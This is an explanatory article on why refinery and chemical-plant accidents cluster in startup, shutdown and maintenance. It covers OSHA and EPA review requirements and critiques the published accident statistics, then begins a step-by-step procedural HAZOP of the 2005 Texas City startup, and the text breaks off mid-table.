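# Accidents during startup, shutdown and maintenance, and what step-by-step safety reviews missed

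## Non-routine operations and the reviews meant to make them safe

Oil refineries and most large chemical plants run continuously, taking in raw material and turning out product for months or years at a time. Engineers design them around a steady state, with every flow, level, pressure and temperature near a fixed value. Automatic controllers make small corrections, while operators watch the readings from a control room and inspect the equipment outdoors. Safeguards are the equipment and human actions meant to prevent or limit an accident once something has gone wrong. They include alarms, automatic trips that shut down a section of the plant, and relief valves that open when pressure gets too high.

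Any work outside steady running is a non-routine operation. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines a startup as a planned series of steps that takes a process from rest to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse. In a turnaround, the company shuts a unit down on a planned date, empties it, opens it, repairs it and restarts it. In online maintenance, a crew repairs one part of a unit while the rest keeps running. Temporary operation and troubleshooting are also non-routine.

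Startup, shutdown and maintenance take up little of the year. Most continuous processes are down for 5% of the time or less, according to *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016). Yet plants suffer many of their worst accidents during these periods, and companies and regulators have built up a series of safety reviews meant to catch the danger beforehand.

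### What changes when a plant leaves steady running

During startup, shutdown and maintenance, operators take over much of the work that automatic controllers do in normal running. They open and close valves by hand in a set order and judge when a vessel is warm or full enough to continue. They also have less practice at these tasks than at normal running. On a unit that restarts once every few years, an operator may have seen only a few startups, perhaps none in their current job.

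Instruments are less reliable during non-routine operations. A level gauge or flow meter is accurate only over the range it was designed for, usually that of normal operation. During startup, the liquid may be colder and denser than the gauge is calibrated for, or the flow may be too small to register. Long idle periods can cause other faults. *Be Smart*, advice from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) on restarting plants after the Covid-19 closures, lists instruments stuck open or closed from disuse and alarms that someone bypassed and never restored.

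Some safeguards have to be turned off during startup. A trip that stops the plant when flow is too low would prevent it from starting, because flow begins at zero, so crews bypass the trip until the flow is up. Other safeguards are on but not yet fully capable. Bridges, a consultant who leads hazard studies, and Marshall, of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, give these gaps as one reason for the higher risk. They describe an accident at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, which inspectors began investigating in November 1993. A lead operator and two very inexperienced helpers were relighting a heater after a two-week maintenance shutdown. They bypassed its safety shutdown features and did not check that the firebox was free of gas. Fuel gas had collected inside and exploded, killing one of them.

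More people are also close enough to be hurt if an accident happens. The US Environmental Protection Agency's alert *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) describes a fire in May 2018 at the Kuraray America plant in Pasadena, Texas, which was preparing to start up after a turnaround. More than 2,000 pounds of ethylene escaped through a relief valve during a pressure test and caught fire. There were 266 employees and contractors on site, and 21 injured workers went to outside medical facilities.

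An idle unit can also be dangerous. At First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in 2002, staff believed that a distillation column shut down five weeks earlier was isolated. The CSB found that the column still held 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical, and that steam leaking through closed valves heated the liquid until it decomposed and exploded. Every procedure assumes a starting state, meaning the condition of the equipment, instruments, connections and people before the first step. At Pascagoula, the actual condition had changed from the assumed one without anyone doing anything.

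### The reviews, in the order an operation meets them

The process hazard analysis (PHA), a formal team study of what can go wrong in a process, comes first, often years before the operation. OSHA's rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee who knows the particular process, and one must know the study method. A team must update the analysis at least every five years.

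The rule lets the company choose among several methods. A widely used one is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which the team applies a fixed list of guide words (prompts such as "more" or "skip") to find departures from what the designers intended. It has two forms, and the difference matters a great deal for startups. In an equipment HAZOP, the team goes through the plant section by section and considers deviations in flow, level, pressure and temperature, usually assuming that the plant is running normally. In a step review, also called a procedural HAZOP, the team goes through a written procedure and asks what happens if the operator skips a step or does it wrong. A team can also run a step review as a what-if study, asking questions freely instead of using guide words.

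Management of change (MOC) is the review of a proposed change before it takes effect. The company must consider the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, how it alters operating procedures, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The company must also inform and train workers whose tasks the change affects before startup. OSHA's list covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It does not include staffing, though a company can review staffing changes the same way. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a new part that satisfies the original design specification.

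On the day of the job, the people running the plant check that the equipment is safe to work on, then issue a permit to work, a document authorising a particular crew to do a particular task. The CSB advises against isolating equipment with a single closed valve, which may leak. It recommends two closed valves with an open bleed between them, a blind flange, or physically disconnecting the equipment. OSHA requires safe work practices for lockout (locking valves and switches so that nobody can re-energise equipment under repair), for entering confined spaces and for opening pipes. The only permit that OSHA's process safety rule specifically requires is for hot work, such as welding and cutting.

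The last review is the pre-startup safety review (PSSR), which takes place before hazardous material enters the equipment. The rule requires the employer to confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place and that the operators have finished their training. For a new facility, the employer must also confirm that the PHA is done and its recommendations are resolved. For a modified facility, the change must have met the MOC requirements. The rule does not say who should take part in the review. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, with a redesigned control system that had not gone through the standard PSSR. According to CSB, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment, and the operators lacked adequate training on the new controls. A vessel exploded and two people died.

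### One repaired pump, five sets of questions

For example, a plant may have two identical pumps, side by side, for moving a flammable liquid. One runs while fitters replace a leaking seal on the other with an identical seal. To return the repaired pump to service, an operator confirms that the fitters have finished, removes the locks, closes the drain and vent valves, opens the suction valve to fill the pump, starts the motor and opens the discharge valve.

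| Review | What it asks about the pump | Does OSHA's rule call for it on this repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment HAZOP | With the plant running, what follows if flow in this line stops, reverses or rises? | No new study. The last PHA covers this section and may be almost five years old. |
| Step review | What follows if the operator opens the suction valve while the drain is still open? | No new study. An earlier one exists only if the PHA team chose to examine this procedure. |
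| MOC | Does the new seal differ from the old one, and what could the difference do? | No. The seal is a replacement in kind. |
| Permit to work | Is the pump isolated, drained and locked before the fitters open it? Have they finished before anyone refills it? | Safe work practices apply. The rule names a written permit only if there is hot work. |
| PSSR | Does the pump match its design, and are the procedures and training ready? | No. Nothing has been modified. |

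If the operator forgets to close the drain valve, flammable liquid runs onto the ground as soon as the suction valve opens. An equipment HAZOP that assumes normal running will tend to treat the drain as closed, and the two reviews that depend on a modification don't happen because nothing has been modified. The remaining safeguards are a step-by-step review, if anyone held one, and whatever check the operators make when the fitters hand back the pump.

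If the new seal is made of a different material, the MOC applies. A PSSR may also be required if the change alters the plant's recorded materials of construction, which are part of the safety information the rule obliges a company to keep. The chance of someone forgetting a drain valve is the same whether or not the seal material changes. Changes to the plant trigger MOC and PSSR, but an operation can be hazardous without any change.

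Even after a turnaround, OSHA's rule does not require a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) if every new part matches its specification. AIChE recommends considering one before restarting any process.

### What US rules require

OSHA's rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The employer must have written steps for initial startup, normal operations, temporary operations, emergency shutdown, emergency operations, normal shutdown, and startup after a turnaround or an emergency shutdown. The employer must also certify every year that these steps are current and accurate.

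The rule's wording on hazard analysis is much broader. The process hazard analysis (PHA) must "identify, evaluate, and control the hazards involved in the process" and address human factors. The rule does not explicitly require the team to review each step of a startup. A company must have both a startup procedure and a PHA, but the rule does not expressly connect them.

Bridges and Marshall argue that the duty exists anyway, since nothing in the rule limits the analysis to normal running. They cite Appendix C, OSHA's compliance guidance, as stating that a PHA needs to cover routine and non-routine activities. In the appendix's milder wording, a PHA "focuses on" equipment, utilities and human actions, with "routine and nonroutine" in parentheses. The appendix is also non-mandatory and, by its own terms, neither adds to nor detracts from the standard's requirements.

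The paper's enforcement cases are better evidence that process hazard analyses (PHAs) must cover non-routine operations. In 1992 OSHA cited a company whose analyses had left out control-room errors, mistakes in opening pipes and improper lockout. After the Ashland explosion, Kentucky's regulators objected that the PHA had evaluated only the normal mode of operation, and under the settlement Ashland redid all its PHAs to cover deviations from procedural steps in every non-continuous mode. So at least one regulator has enforced the broad reading. But a settlement binds only its parties, and the paper carries a notice that it is not OSHA policy. Contra Costa County in California, home to several refineries, settled the question locally with an ordinance that specifically requires a PHA of procedures. Elsewhere, a valid PHA may not have covered startup.

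EPA's counterpart is 40 CFR Part 68, the Risk Management Program, which addresses harm to the surrounding community as well as to workers. It covers about 11,500 facilities, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. Its strictest tier, Program 3, borrows from OSHA's standard, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The overlap is close. eCFR's *Operating procedures* opens with the same list of operating phases, and the pre-startup review likewise applies only to new and significantly modified sites. The less strict Program 2 comes slightly closer to requiring a step-by-step review. eCFR's *Hazard review* requires a review of the hazards of the "regulated substances, process, and procedures", but does not mention the steps within those procedures.

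EPA tightened Part 68 in 2017, withdrew or modified much of that in 2019 and restored many of the requirements in 2024, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In March 2025 the agency announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 version, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to undo most of the accident-prevention additions. Comments closed on 11 May, and the proposal was still pending in August. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026, according to its note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

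The EPA summary of the proposal lists no change to the required operating phases, MOC or the pre-startup review. The proposal would, however, drop the 2024 provisions on employees' authority to stop work, which Program 3 sites would otherwise have to meet by May 2027. That authority is most useful during a startup, when someone on site may be the first to notice that the plant is not responding to the procedure as expected.

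### Rare operations and novel ones

"Non-routine" covers two quite different situations. One is a rare operation, which a plant seldom performs but has a written procedure for. The standard example is restarting a refinery unit after a turnaround. The crew may be out of practice, but people have carried out the steps before, and some of those people can sit on the review team.

A novel operation is one that nobody has done before on that plant and that has no written procedure when the need arises. A step review can't be done because there are no written steps to review. Bridges and Marshall say their approach applies only where the steps are well defined, by which they mean written.

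The troubleshooting at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014 shows the difficulty. After a shutdown, a solid plug formed in a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. EPA reports that over several days the staff located the plug, loosened it with hot water on the outside of the pipe, and opened valves to a vent line to relieve the pressure. The vent line led into a building through open drains. When the plug dissolved, liquid methyl mercaptan came out of the drains, and four employees died. A process hazard analysis (PHA) three years earlier had identified such plugs as a hazard but recommended nothing. A management of change (MOC) review of the hot water and the valve changes might have exposed the danger, but the plant did not hold one.

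A crew facing a novel job can stop, write down the steps it plans to take and have them reviewed. The crew then has a written procedure, but the reviewers must still work out what each mistake would lead to without having seen the job done successfully.

Some operations that look rare on paper are closer to novel in practice. At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in 2013, operators brought a spare heat exchanger into service using generic procedures that did not specify the valves or their sequence. They sent heating water through one side while the valves on the other side were shut. Hydrocarbon trapped there vaporised and burst the exchanger, killing two people and injuring 167. Because the procedures lacked these steps, a reviewer could not have used them to ask what would happen if the operator opened the water before the hydrocarbon valves. An operation counts as rare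 rather than novel only if its written steps fit the equipment as it now stands, in enough detail for someone to question each step.

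## How large a share of accidents happens outside normal running

Estimates of the share of serious process accidents that happen outside normal running range from about a quarter to three-quarters. Regulators, trade magazines and equipment vendors repeat the higher figures, often without giving the sample, period or definition behind them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each author counted as normal running.

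### Where the common figures come from

The oldest count still cited covers 1970 to 1989. Bridges and Marshall report that 60% to 75% of major accidents in continuous processes in those years happened during non-routine operations, mainly startup and online maintenance. They credit the figure to a 1989 article by B. Rasmussen in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, but do not say how many accidents Rasmussen studied or how severe an accident had to be to count as major.

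Bridges and colleagues put the share at 69% of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010, from a list they drew up for a 2011 conference. A chart caption calls these the 47 largest process safety accidents of the period but doesn't say how size was measured, which could be by deaths, money or material released. No whole number out of 47 comes to 69%, since 32 accidents would be 68% and 33 would be 70%. The 69% may come from adding up rounded slices of the chart. The abstract of the conference paper, *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation Required for Non-Routine Modes* by Bridges, Tew and Clark, gives "about 75%" instead. With so few accidents, the two figures are hard to tell apart statistically. Even if the 47 were a random sample, a result of 69% would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

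Bridges and Marshall also report a poll of more than 50 clients, in which 70% of the clients' moderate and major accidents were reported to have happened during non-routine operations. This is weaker evidence than a list of accidents, because outsiders cannot check how each client classified its own accidents.

The 50% figure is the furthest removed from its original source. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Safety Digest* attributes it to "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry". That study is a Chemical Processing magazine article, *Tame Your Transient Operations*, in which Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical explain a review method their company uses. They took the figure from three articles that I. M. Duguid published in 1998 in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin* of the UK's Institution of Chemical Engineers. *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety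 Incidents*, by the consultancy LNS Research, traces the figure further back, to about 500 incidents collected in 1996, and gives the share as 53%. Duguid's titles refer to the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries, so the sample was not limited to refining.

Later retellings made the figure look newer than it was. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) repeated the 2010 date, and Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* described the article as "a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil". The companion claim, that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operation, also spread. Carugo (2018), in *Looking to boost safety?*, repeated it on behalf of Emerson, which sells plant automation. LNS Research concedes that newer data to validate the statistic are not readily available,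 and relies on industry consensus instead. Duguid, however, continued counting incidents, and *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) describes a database of 1,000.

Ostrowski and Keim also define "transient" broadly, including not just planned startups and shutdowns but also runaway reactions, unscheduled shutdowns and operators' responses to emergencies. An accident that begins in steady running and ends in an emergency could be counted in their 50%, depending on when the person classifying it considers it to have started.

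According to the CSB's digest, process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations. The digest cites a 1995 guideline from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored affiliate of AIChE, and the guideline cites the 1992 edition of Marsh & McLennan's survey of large property losses. The figure therefore covers only startup, not shutdown or maintenance, and is based on expensive accidents from more than thirty years ago.

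The tenfold figure comes from Amoco, the oil company that ran a refinery in Texas City, Texas, before its merger with BP. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which investigates a 2005 explosion at that refinery, Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal operation. The source is an internal memo dated 1 May 1996. Such an analysis has an advantage over lists of famous accidents because a company can know both its incidents and the hours its units spent starting up. But the CSB doesn't give the number of incidents or Amoco's definition of one, and it doesn't say whether Amoco took those hours into account.

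### The same hundred losses under different definitions

Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, give a count that a reader can take apart. The two insurance engineers studied 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015. Each had cost more than $50 million in property damage and lost business. They assigned every loss to one of four operating modes, and they published the definitions:

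- *Normal*: steady conditions within normal limits.
- *Maintenance*: a maintenance job directly relevant to the loss, including preparing the equipment and putting it back in service.
- *Non-routine or infrequent*: planned operations such as startup, planned shutdown, and switching from one piece of equipment to another.
- *Abnormal or unplanned*: upsets, operation outside safe limits, and emergency responses.

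The paper breaks down losses by type of operation, separately for 43 mechanical failures, such as corroded pipes, and for the other 57 losses. Together, the two groups include 36 losses in normal operation, 17 in maintenance, 30 in non-routine operations and 17 in abnormal operations. The share outside normal running depends on which of the last three categories are counted.

| What counts as outside normal running | Losses out of 100 |
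|---|---|
| Startup only | 19 |
| Startup and maintenance | 36 |
| Maintenance and all planned non-routine operations | 47 |
| All of those, plus upsets and emergencies | 64 |

Of one hundred major losses, 19% happened during startup and 64% happened outside normal operation, so people can make the share look low or high by choosing which figure to quote.

Startup accounts for 19 of the 100 large losses in this sample and planned shutdown for none, although some writers group the dangers of "startup and shutdown" together. Equipment switching accounts for nine, and that category includes changing over storage tanks as they fill, which some sites must do often.

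*Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry*, a 2022 conference paper, classifies 100 significant incidents in seven industries by stage in the life of the plant, from commissioning through operation and maintenance to decommissioning. Startup is not a separate category, so restarting a unit after a power cut counts as operation, as does switching pumps. The paper places 75% of the incidents in routine operation and only 22% in maintenance, which seems to contradict the evidence above, but the operation share can include startups.

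If Jarvis and Goddard's losses are sorted the same way, with every loss outside maintenance counted as operation, 83 fall under operation and 17 under maintenance. Moving five of the 19 startups to maintenance, because they followed a repair, would make it 78 and 22, close to the 75% for operation in the 2022 abstract. That abstract reports that the vast majority of its maintenance incidents took place during shutdown and startup, so at least some startups were evidently counted as maintenance. The causes look similar too. Equipment failure made up 60% of the immediate causes in the operation stage, which would be about 45 of the 100 incidents, against Jarvis and Goddard's 43 mechanical failures. The two samples differ in industries and in how incidents were selected, so the match could be partly luck, but the 75% still does not show that most accidents happen in steady running.

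Individual accidents can be just as hard to classify. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, describes the April 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, where the plant made PVC in batches in 24 reactors. An operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one, overrode the interlock on its bottom valve and opened it in the middle of production. The escaping vapour exploded and killed five people. Clarke treats cleaning as a transient operation, but workers cleaned each reactor after every batch, and the reactor that released the vapour was running normally. A reviewer could reasonably classify this accident as normal, non-routine or maintenance.

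The exchanger rupture at Geismar can also be classified either way. The plant had been running on its other exchanger for 16 months and was still in production at the time. Under Jarvis and Goddard's definitions, bringing the spare into service is equipment switching, which is non-routine. Someone classifying accidents by the state of the whole plant would call it normal operation.

An accident can also happen in a different phase of operation from its cause. Eight of Jarvis and Goddard's startup losses were mechanical failures, in which the changing conditions of startup exposed a weakness that nobody had noticed in steady running. The weakness might have grown over years of normal operation. Eight losses in the set came from components of the wrong material, which were installed during construction or maintenance and then corroded early. If such a component fails years later in steady running,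 the loss counts as one from normal operation, although the mistake was made when the component was installed.

Writers who reuse counts like these tend to drop the qualifiers. Clarke, who works for the insurer Swiss Re, reviewed 140 losses up to 2021, but the percentages he quotes come from the earlier analysis of 100. He correctly reports that transient operations made up 63% of the losses due to failures of operation. Those failures were 57% of the total, so the 63% represents 36 of the 100 losses. Later in the paper, he writes that transient operations "account for the vast percentage of losses", without limiting the claim to operational failures. Of all 100 losses, including the mechanical ones, 47 were in the non-routine and abnormal categories.

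### Turning a share into a rate

A share of accidents means little until it is set beside a share of time. If plants spent half their lives starting up, half of all accidents during startup would be unremarkable. The comparison needs two quantities: *f*, the share of accidents that happen in the operations of interest, and *t*, the share of time the plant spends in them. The ratio of the two hourly accident rates is

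R = (f / t) ÷ ((1 − f) / (1 − t))

The first bracket is the share of accidents that happen in non-routine operations divided by the share of time spent in them, and the second is the same ratio for normal operations. With Bridges and Marshall's figures of 69% of accidents and 5% of time, the brackets come to 13.8 and about 0.33, so R is about 42. This is consistent with their statement that a major accident is "30 to 50 times" more likely in non-routine operations.

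| Share of accidents (*f*) | Share of time (*t*) | Rate ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 5% | 42 |
| 69% | 10% | 20 |
| 69% | 30% | 5 |
| 50% | 5% | 19 |
| 50% | 10% | 9 |
| 22% | 5% | 5 |

The ratio is very sensitive to the time share, the number with the least evidence behind it. Bridges and colleagues wrote in 2011 that plants are in non-routine operation for 1% to 5% of the year. With their figure of 75% of accidents, the ratio would be 57 if the time share is 5% and almost 300 if it is 1%. The range "thirty to fifty times" therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about hours, although it looks like a margin of error.

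The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's digest reports that most incidents occur during startup, that startup is only a small portion of a plant's life, and that incidents are five times more frequent in startup than in normal operations. By the same formula, these claims conflict if "five times" is a ratio of hourly rates. If a plant spent 5% of its time starting up, startup would account for 21% of incidents. For startup to account for more than half, its share of the plant's time, *t*, must be large enough that 5*t* is greater than 1 − *t*. That means *t* must be more than one-sixth, or about 61 days a year.

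The statements can both be true if "five times" compares incident counts, with five in startup for every one in normal running. Startup would then account for about 83% of the incidents in those two modes. Jarvis and Goddard's data show the opposite pattern, with 19 losses in startup and 36 in normal operation. The CSB had already printed the two statements side by side in its 2007 Texas City report and credited both to the 1995 guideline, so the conflict probably began there. The fivefold figure is better quoted without the "majority" claim.

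Amoco's tenfold figure is easier to reconcile with the others. If incidents are ten times as frequent per hour in non-routine operations, those operations account for half of all incidents when they take up one-eleventh of the time, or 33 days a year. At 10% of the time, they would account for 53%, the same share that LNS Research gives for the incidents collected in 1996. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Amoco's figure was for startups and the 53% was for all types of transient operations.

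### Hours that the 5% leaves out

Bridges and Marshall's 5% is the share of time a process is shut down. However, the accidents they count include those during online maintenance, which crews do while the plant is running. These accidents are therefore included in *f*, but the hours spent on that maintenance are not included in *t*.

The 1989 explosion at the Phillips 66 polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, was a non-routine accident by Bridges and Marshall's definition, even though the plant was running. Workers made mistakes while clearing a plugged settling leg (a section of pipe below the reactor), a job that Phillips did with the reactors in operation. The disaster killed 23 workers, according to the federal citation.

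The omission can be large enough to change the result. If crews were busy with online maintenance for a further 25% of the year, *t* would rise to 30% and the ratio would fall from 42 to 5. The 25% is only an illustration, but it is plausible for a big site. Where some crew is repairing something nearly every day, *t* approaches 100% and the formula breaks down, because maintenance in one part of the site overlaps with normal running elsewhere. A sound comparison would need the hours crews spent on each kind of job, or the number of jobs.

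For startup, the error is in the opposite direction, because downtime also includes the days or weeks when a unit is cold, open and empty. If startups took 2% of the year, Jarvis and Goddard's 19 startup losses would imply a loss rate 11 times that of all other hours. At 1% of the year, it would be 23 times. However, their category includes the startup of single pieces of equipment as well as whole plants, so it covers more hours than unit restarts alone.

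A typical plant's downtime may also be the wrong figure for the plants that had the accidents. A unit with unreliable equipment shuts down and restarts more often than a well-kept one, which gives it more startup hours and more worn parts that can fail during them. LNS Research links reliability to safety in general terms. Dividing accidents at unreliable plants by the startup hours of average plants makes startup look more dangerous per hour than it is.

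Even a good hourly ratio would not give the chance of an accident in one particular startup. Suppose a plant has one chance in 1,000 of a major accident during a full year of normal running. If non-routine work takes up 5% of the year, or about 18 days, and has 42 times the hourly accident rate, the chance of a major accident during that work would be about one in 480 each year. That is about twice the risk of a full year of normal running, but a crew could still do the work for decades without a disaster and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

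### Selection and interest

None of these lists is a random sample of accidents. Jarvis and Goddard kept only losses for which they had enough information to determine the cause, and they warn that their paper is not a detailed statistical analysis. Bridges and Marshall took the largest accidents, which are also the ones with long public reports. It is hard to know whether investigators write more about startups than about corroded pipes, though a startup gives them more to report, including a sequence of decisions and people to interview.

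The share also depends on how accident size is measured. The 2005 startup explosion at Texas City killed 15 people, at a time when turnarounds on neighbouring units had greatly increased the number of contractors nearby. The same explosion in an ordinary week might have destroyed as much equipment but killed fewer people. Ranking accidents by deaths will therefore give non-routine operations a larger share, even if releases are no more frequent then. Ranking them by financial loss avoids this bias but misses deadly accidents that did little damage, as Jarvis and Goddard acknowledge.

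Several of the people who published these figures benefit from a high one. Bridges leads hazard studies for a living, and the 70% comes from his firm's own clients. Ostrowski and Keim were presenting a method that ExxonMobil had already introduced at most of its manufacturing sites. In neither article do they look for a count that might weaken their case. Their interest justifies asking for the underlying list of accidents, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the claim. Insurers pay for large losses whatever the operating mode, so they gain little from blaming startups for corrosion. Jarvis and Goddard recommend step-by-step reviews and cite both the ExxonMobil article and the Bridges paper, but they classified the losses by operating mode themselves and still put 64% outside normal operation.

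During the pandemic, many sites put off their turnarounds. Marsh's *100 Largest Losses in the Hydrocarbon Industry* (2022) suggests that the drop in maintenance and transient operations probably helped to avoid incidents. But companies also froze new projects and ran many plants well below their limits, and those changes could just as easily explain any fall in losses.

### What can safely be said

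In the best documented count of large fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites, about half happened during maintenance or planned non-routine operations. Including upsets and emergencies raises the share to nearly two-thirds. Figures of 70% or more come from small lists or polls. There is less evidence for smaller incidents and for other industries.

Startup is almost certainly more dangerous per hour than normal running, and a rough estimate of the hours is enough to show it. Startup accounted for 19% of the losses, so its hourly rate would be average only if plants spent 19% of their time, or 69 days a year, starting up. A continuous plant that is down for 5% of the year is down for 18 days in total, and even a generous allowance for starting single pieces of equipment is unlikely to close the gap. The 2022 study that seemed to disagree also supports this conclusion. It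 found that 22% of incidents happened in maintenance, mostly around shutdowns and startups. If those stages took 5% of the time, their incident rate would be about five times that of normal running.

There is still no settled figure for how much more dangerous each hour outside normal running is. Reasonable choices of definition and hours can give five, ten or forty times the accident rate of normal running. The published figures do not establish a higher hourly rate for online maintenance, because they leave out the hours spent on it.

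Of Jarvis and Goddard's 57 losses whose root cause was not corrosion or another mechanical failure, only five happened during normal running. This may be the most useful number for someone reviewing an operation, because reviews of a startup or a repair deal mainly with what people do to the plant and how the plant responds.

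## Reviewing a procedure step by step, tried on the Texas City startup

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting a unit after a turnaround. According to the CSB, the night shift had put some liquid in the tower and stopped. The day shift resumed pumping with the tower's outlet shut, and lit the furnace that heated the liquid. Flammable liquid overflowed through the relief valves into a drum and out of its open stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people.

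The crew had a written startup procedure, so a team could have reviewed it step by step beforehand. The refinery held three HAZOPs of the unit between 1993 and 2003, as well as a separate review of its relief system, but none of them led it to protect the tower against overfilling. Trying a step review on the same startup gives some idea of whether it would have done better.

Bridges and Marshall describe a step review as a way to make sure that a plant has enough safeguards for when someone fails to follow the procedure, which they regard as inevitable. Checking that the procedure is correct is a separate task. They contrast a step review with a job safety analysis, in which a team looks for ways a worker could fall or get burned. That team may see no hazard in opening a steam valve before a feed valve, because neither valve endangers the operator. In a step review, the team would ask what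 the steam does to a reactor with no feed flowing, and might find that it overheats the contents until they decompose.

### How a team carries out the review

Before a team reviews a procedure, Bridges and Marshall want it to be at least 90% accurate and in actual use by operators. If it is not, they advise rewriting it first. They also suggest walking through it in the plant with an operator. The review team is much like the one for an equipment HAZOP, except that operators matter more. A thorough review usually needs a senior operator, who can describe how crews really do the job, and a junior one, who is more likely to notice wording that makes sense only to people who already know the job.

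The team first writes down the starting state that the procedure assumes, then splits each written step into single actions. "Close the drain and vent valves" is two actions, because an operator can do one and forget the other. The team applies the guide words to each action. For every deviation that could do harm, it records the cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any recommendation.

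"Operator error" is too vague to be useful as a cause. The team has to ask why someone would make the mistake, because the possible reasons, such as a badly labelled valve, a confusing display or one person doing two jobs at once, have different remedies.

Bridges and Marshall give a sample worksheet for a refinery unit that has lost its cooling water. One step tells operators to "block in" the feed to two reactors at the flow control valves, because feed without cooling could cause a runaway reaction. The review team noticed that an operator might not take "block in" to mean closing the control valve from the control room. The valve could then open fully at restart and let in too much feed. It recommended using common terms in all procedures.

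It also found two steps in the wrong order. The written procedure had operators close the valves before stopping the feed pump, which can damage the pump's seal and start a fire. In practice, operators were already stopping the pump first. The team recommended changing the procedure to match, so that a newcomer who followed the written steps would not start a fire.

### Guide words, two questions or what-if

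The procedural form of HAZOP is the oldest form and dates from the 1960s at the British chemical company ICI. It grew out of the two questions of what happens if someone skips a step or does it wrong. ICI's engineers divided these into seven guide words to be more thorough, and practitioners added an optional eighth, "missing", in the early 1990s. The examples below use the repaired pump that an operator is returning to service.

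| Guide word | Meaning | Example with the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The procedure lacks a step that should come before this one. | No step covers closing the vent valve. |
| Skip | The operator does not do the action. | The drain stays open. |
| Part of | The operator does only some of several nearly simultaneous actions. | The operator closes the drain but not the vent. |
| More | The operator does too much, or does it too fast. | The operator opens the suction valve so quickly that liquid surges into the pump. |
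| Less | The operator does too little, or does it too slowly. | The operator opens the suction valve only part of the way. |
| Out of sequence | The operator does the action too early. | The operator opens the suction valve before closing the drain. |
| As well as | The operator does the action correctly and does something else too. | The operator closes the drain, and also a valve on the running pump. |
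| Other than, or reverse | The operator uses the wrong device, or uses the right one in the wrong way. | The operator unlocks a different pump, which fitters are still repairing. |

"Other than" always implies "skip" as well, since an operator who opens the wrong valve has left the right one shut.

No guide word is defined as doing an action too late. Bridges and Marshall define "out of sequence" only as doing an action too early. A team can still consider a late action under "less", which includes doing something too slowly, or by treating the next action as too early, but someone on the team has to think of it. This gap matters for Texas City, where operators did open the tower's outlet, but about three hours after they resumed pumping liquid in.

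In the shorter version of the method, the team goes back to the two original questions. "Not done" replaces "skip", "part of" and "missing", and "done wrong" replaces the rest. In a what-if review, the team reads the whole procedure instead of going through the actions one by one, and asks, "What mistakes will lead to our consequences of interest?" This is much faster, but the team has to know beforehand which consequences to look for.

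Bridges and Marshall reserve the seven guide words for procedures with extreme hazards. They recommend the two questions for less complex tasks or less severe consequences, and what-if for simple, low-hazard or very well understood jobs. An experienced leader can also use the two questions more widely, since they know the full list and can make up for what the two questions leave out. Bridges and Bridges (2020), in *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA*, rely more on the quicker methods. In their approach, the team ranks procedures by complexity and consequence, and usually applies only the two questions even to the most hazardous group.

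The reason is meeting time. After the 1989 Phillips explosion, a team spent two and a half 40-hour weeks applying the seven guide words to about 700 steps for the first rebuilt plant, or about seven steps an hour. Bridges and Marshall estimate that the two questions would have taken less than two weeks with little or no loss of thoroughness, but nobody reviewed the same steps both ways to check.

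### Four actions from the Texas City procedure

The tower was 170 feet tall and separated a liquid called raffinate into a light and a heavy product. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so a reading of 50% meant about 6.5 feet of liquid and 100% meant 9 feet. The procedure required operators to fill the tower to a 50% reading and set the control valve on the bottom outlet to automatic, so that it would hold that level by sending heavy raffinate to storage. They were then to light the furnace and heat the liquid slowly.

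The table applies the guide words to these actions. Some entries look more obvious now than they would have in 2004, because anyone filling in the table today knows how the startup ended.

| Action | Deviation | What could follow | Safeguards a team would probably credit | Does it reveal the overfill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill to a 50% reading | More: the operator fills past the top of the gauge. | Nobody can tell how much liquid is in the tower. If feed continues, it reaches the top. | Level reading, alarm at 72%, separate switch at 78%, sight glass | Yes |
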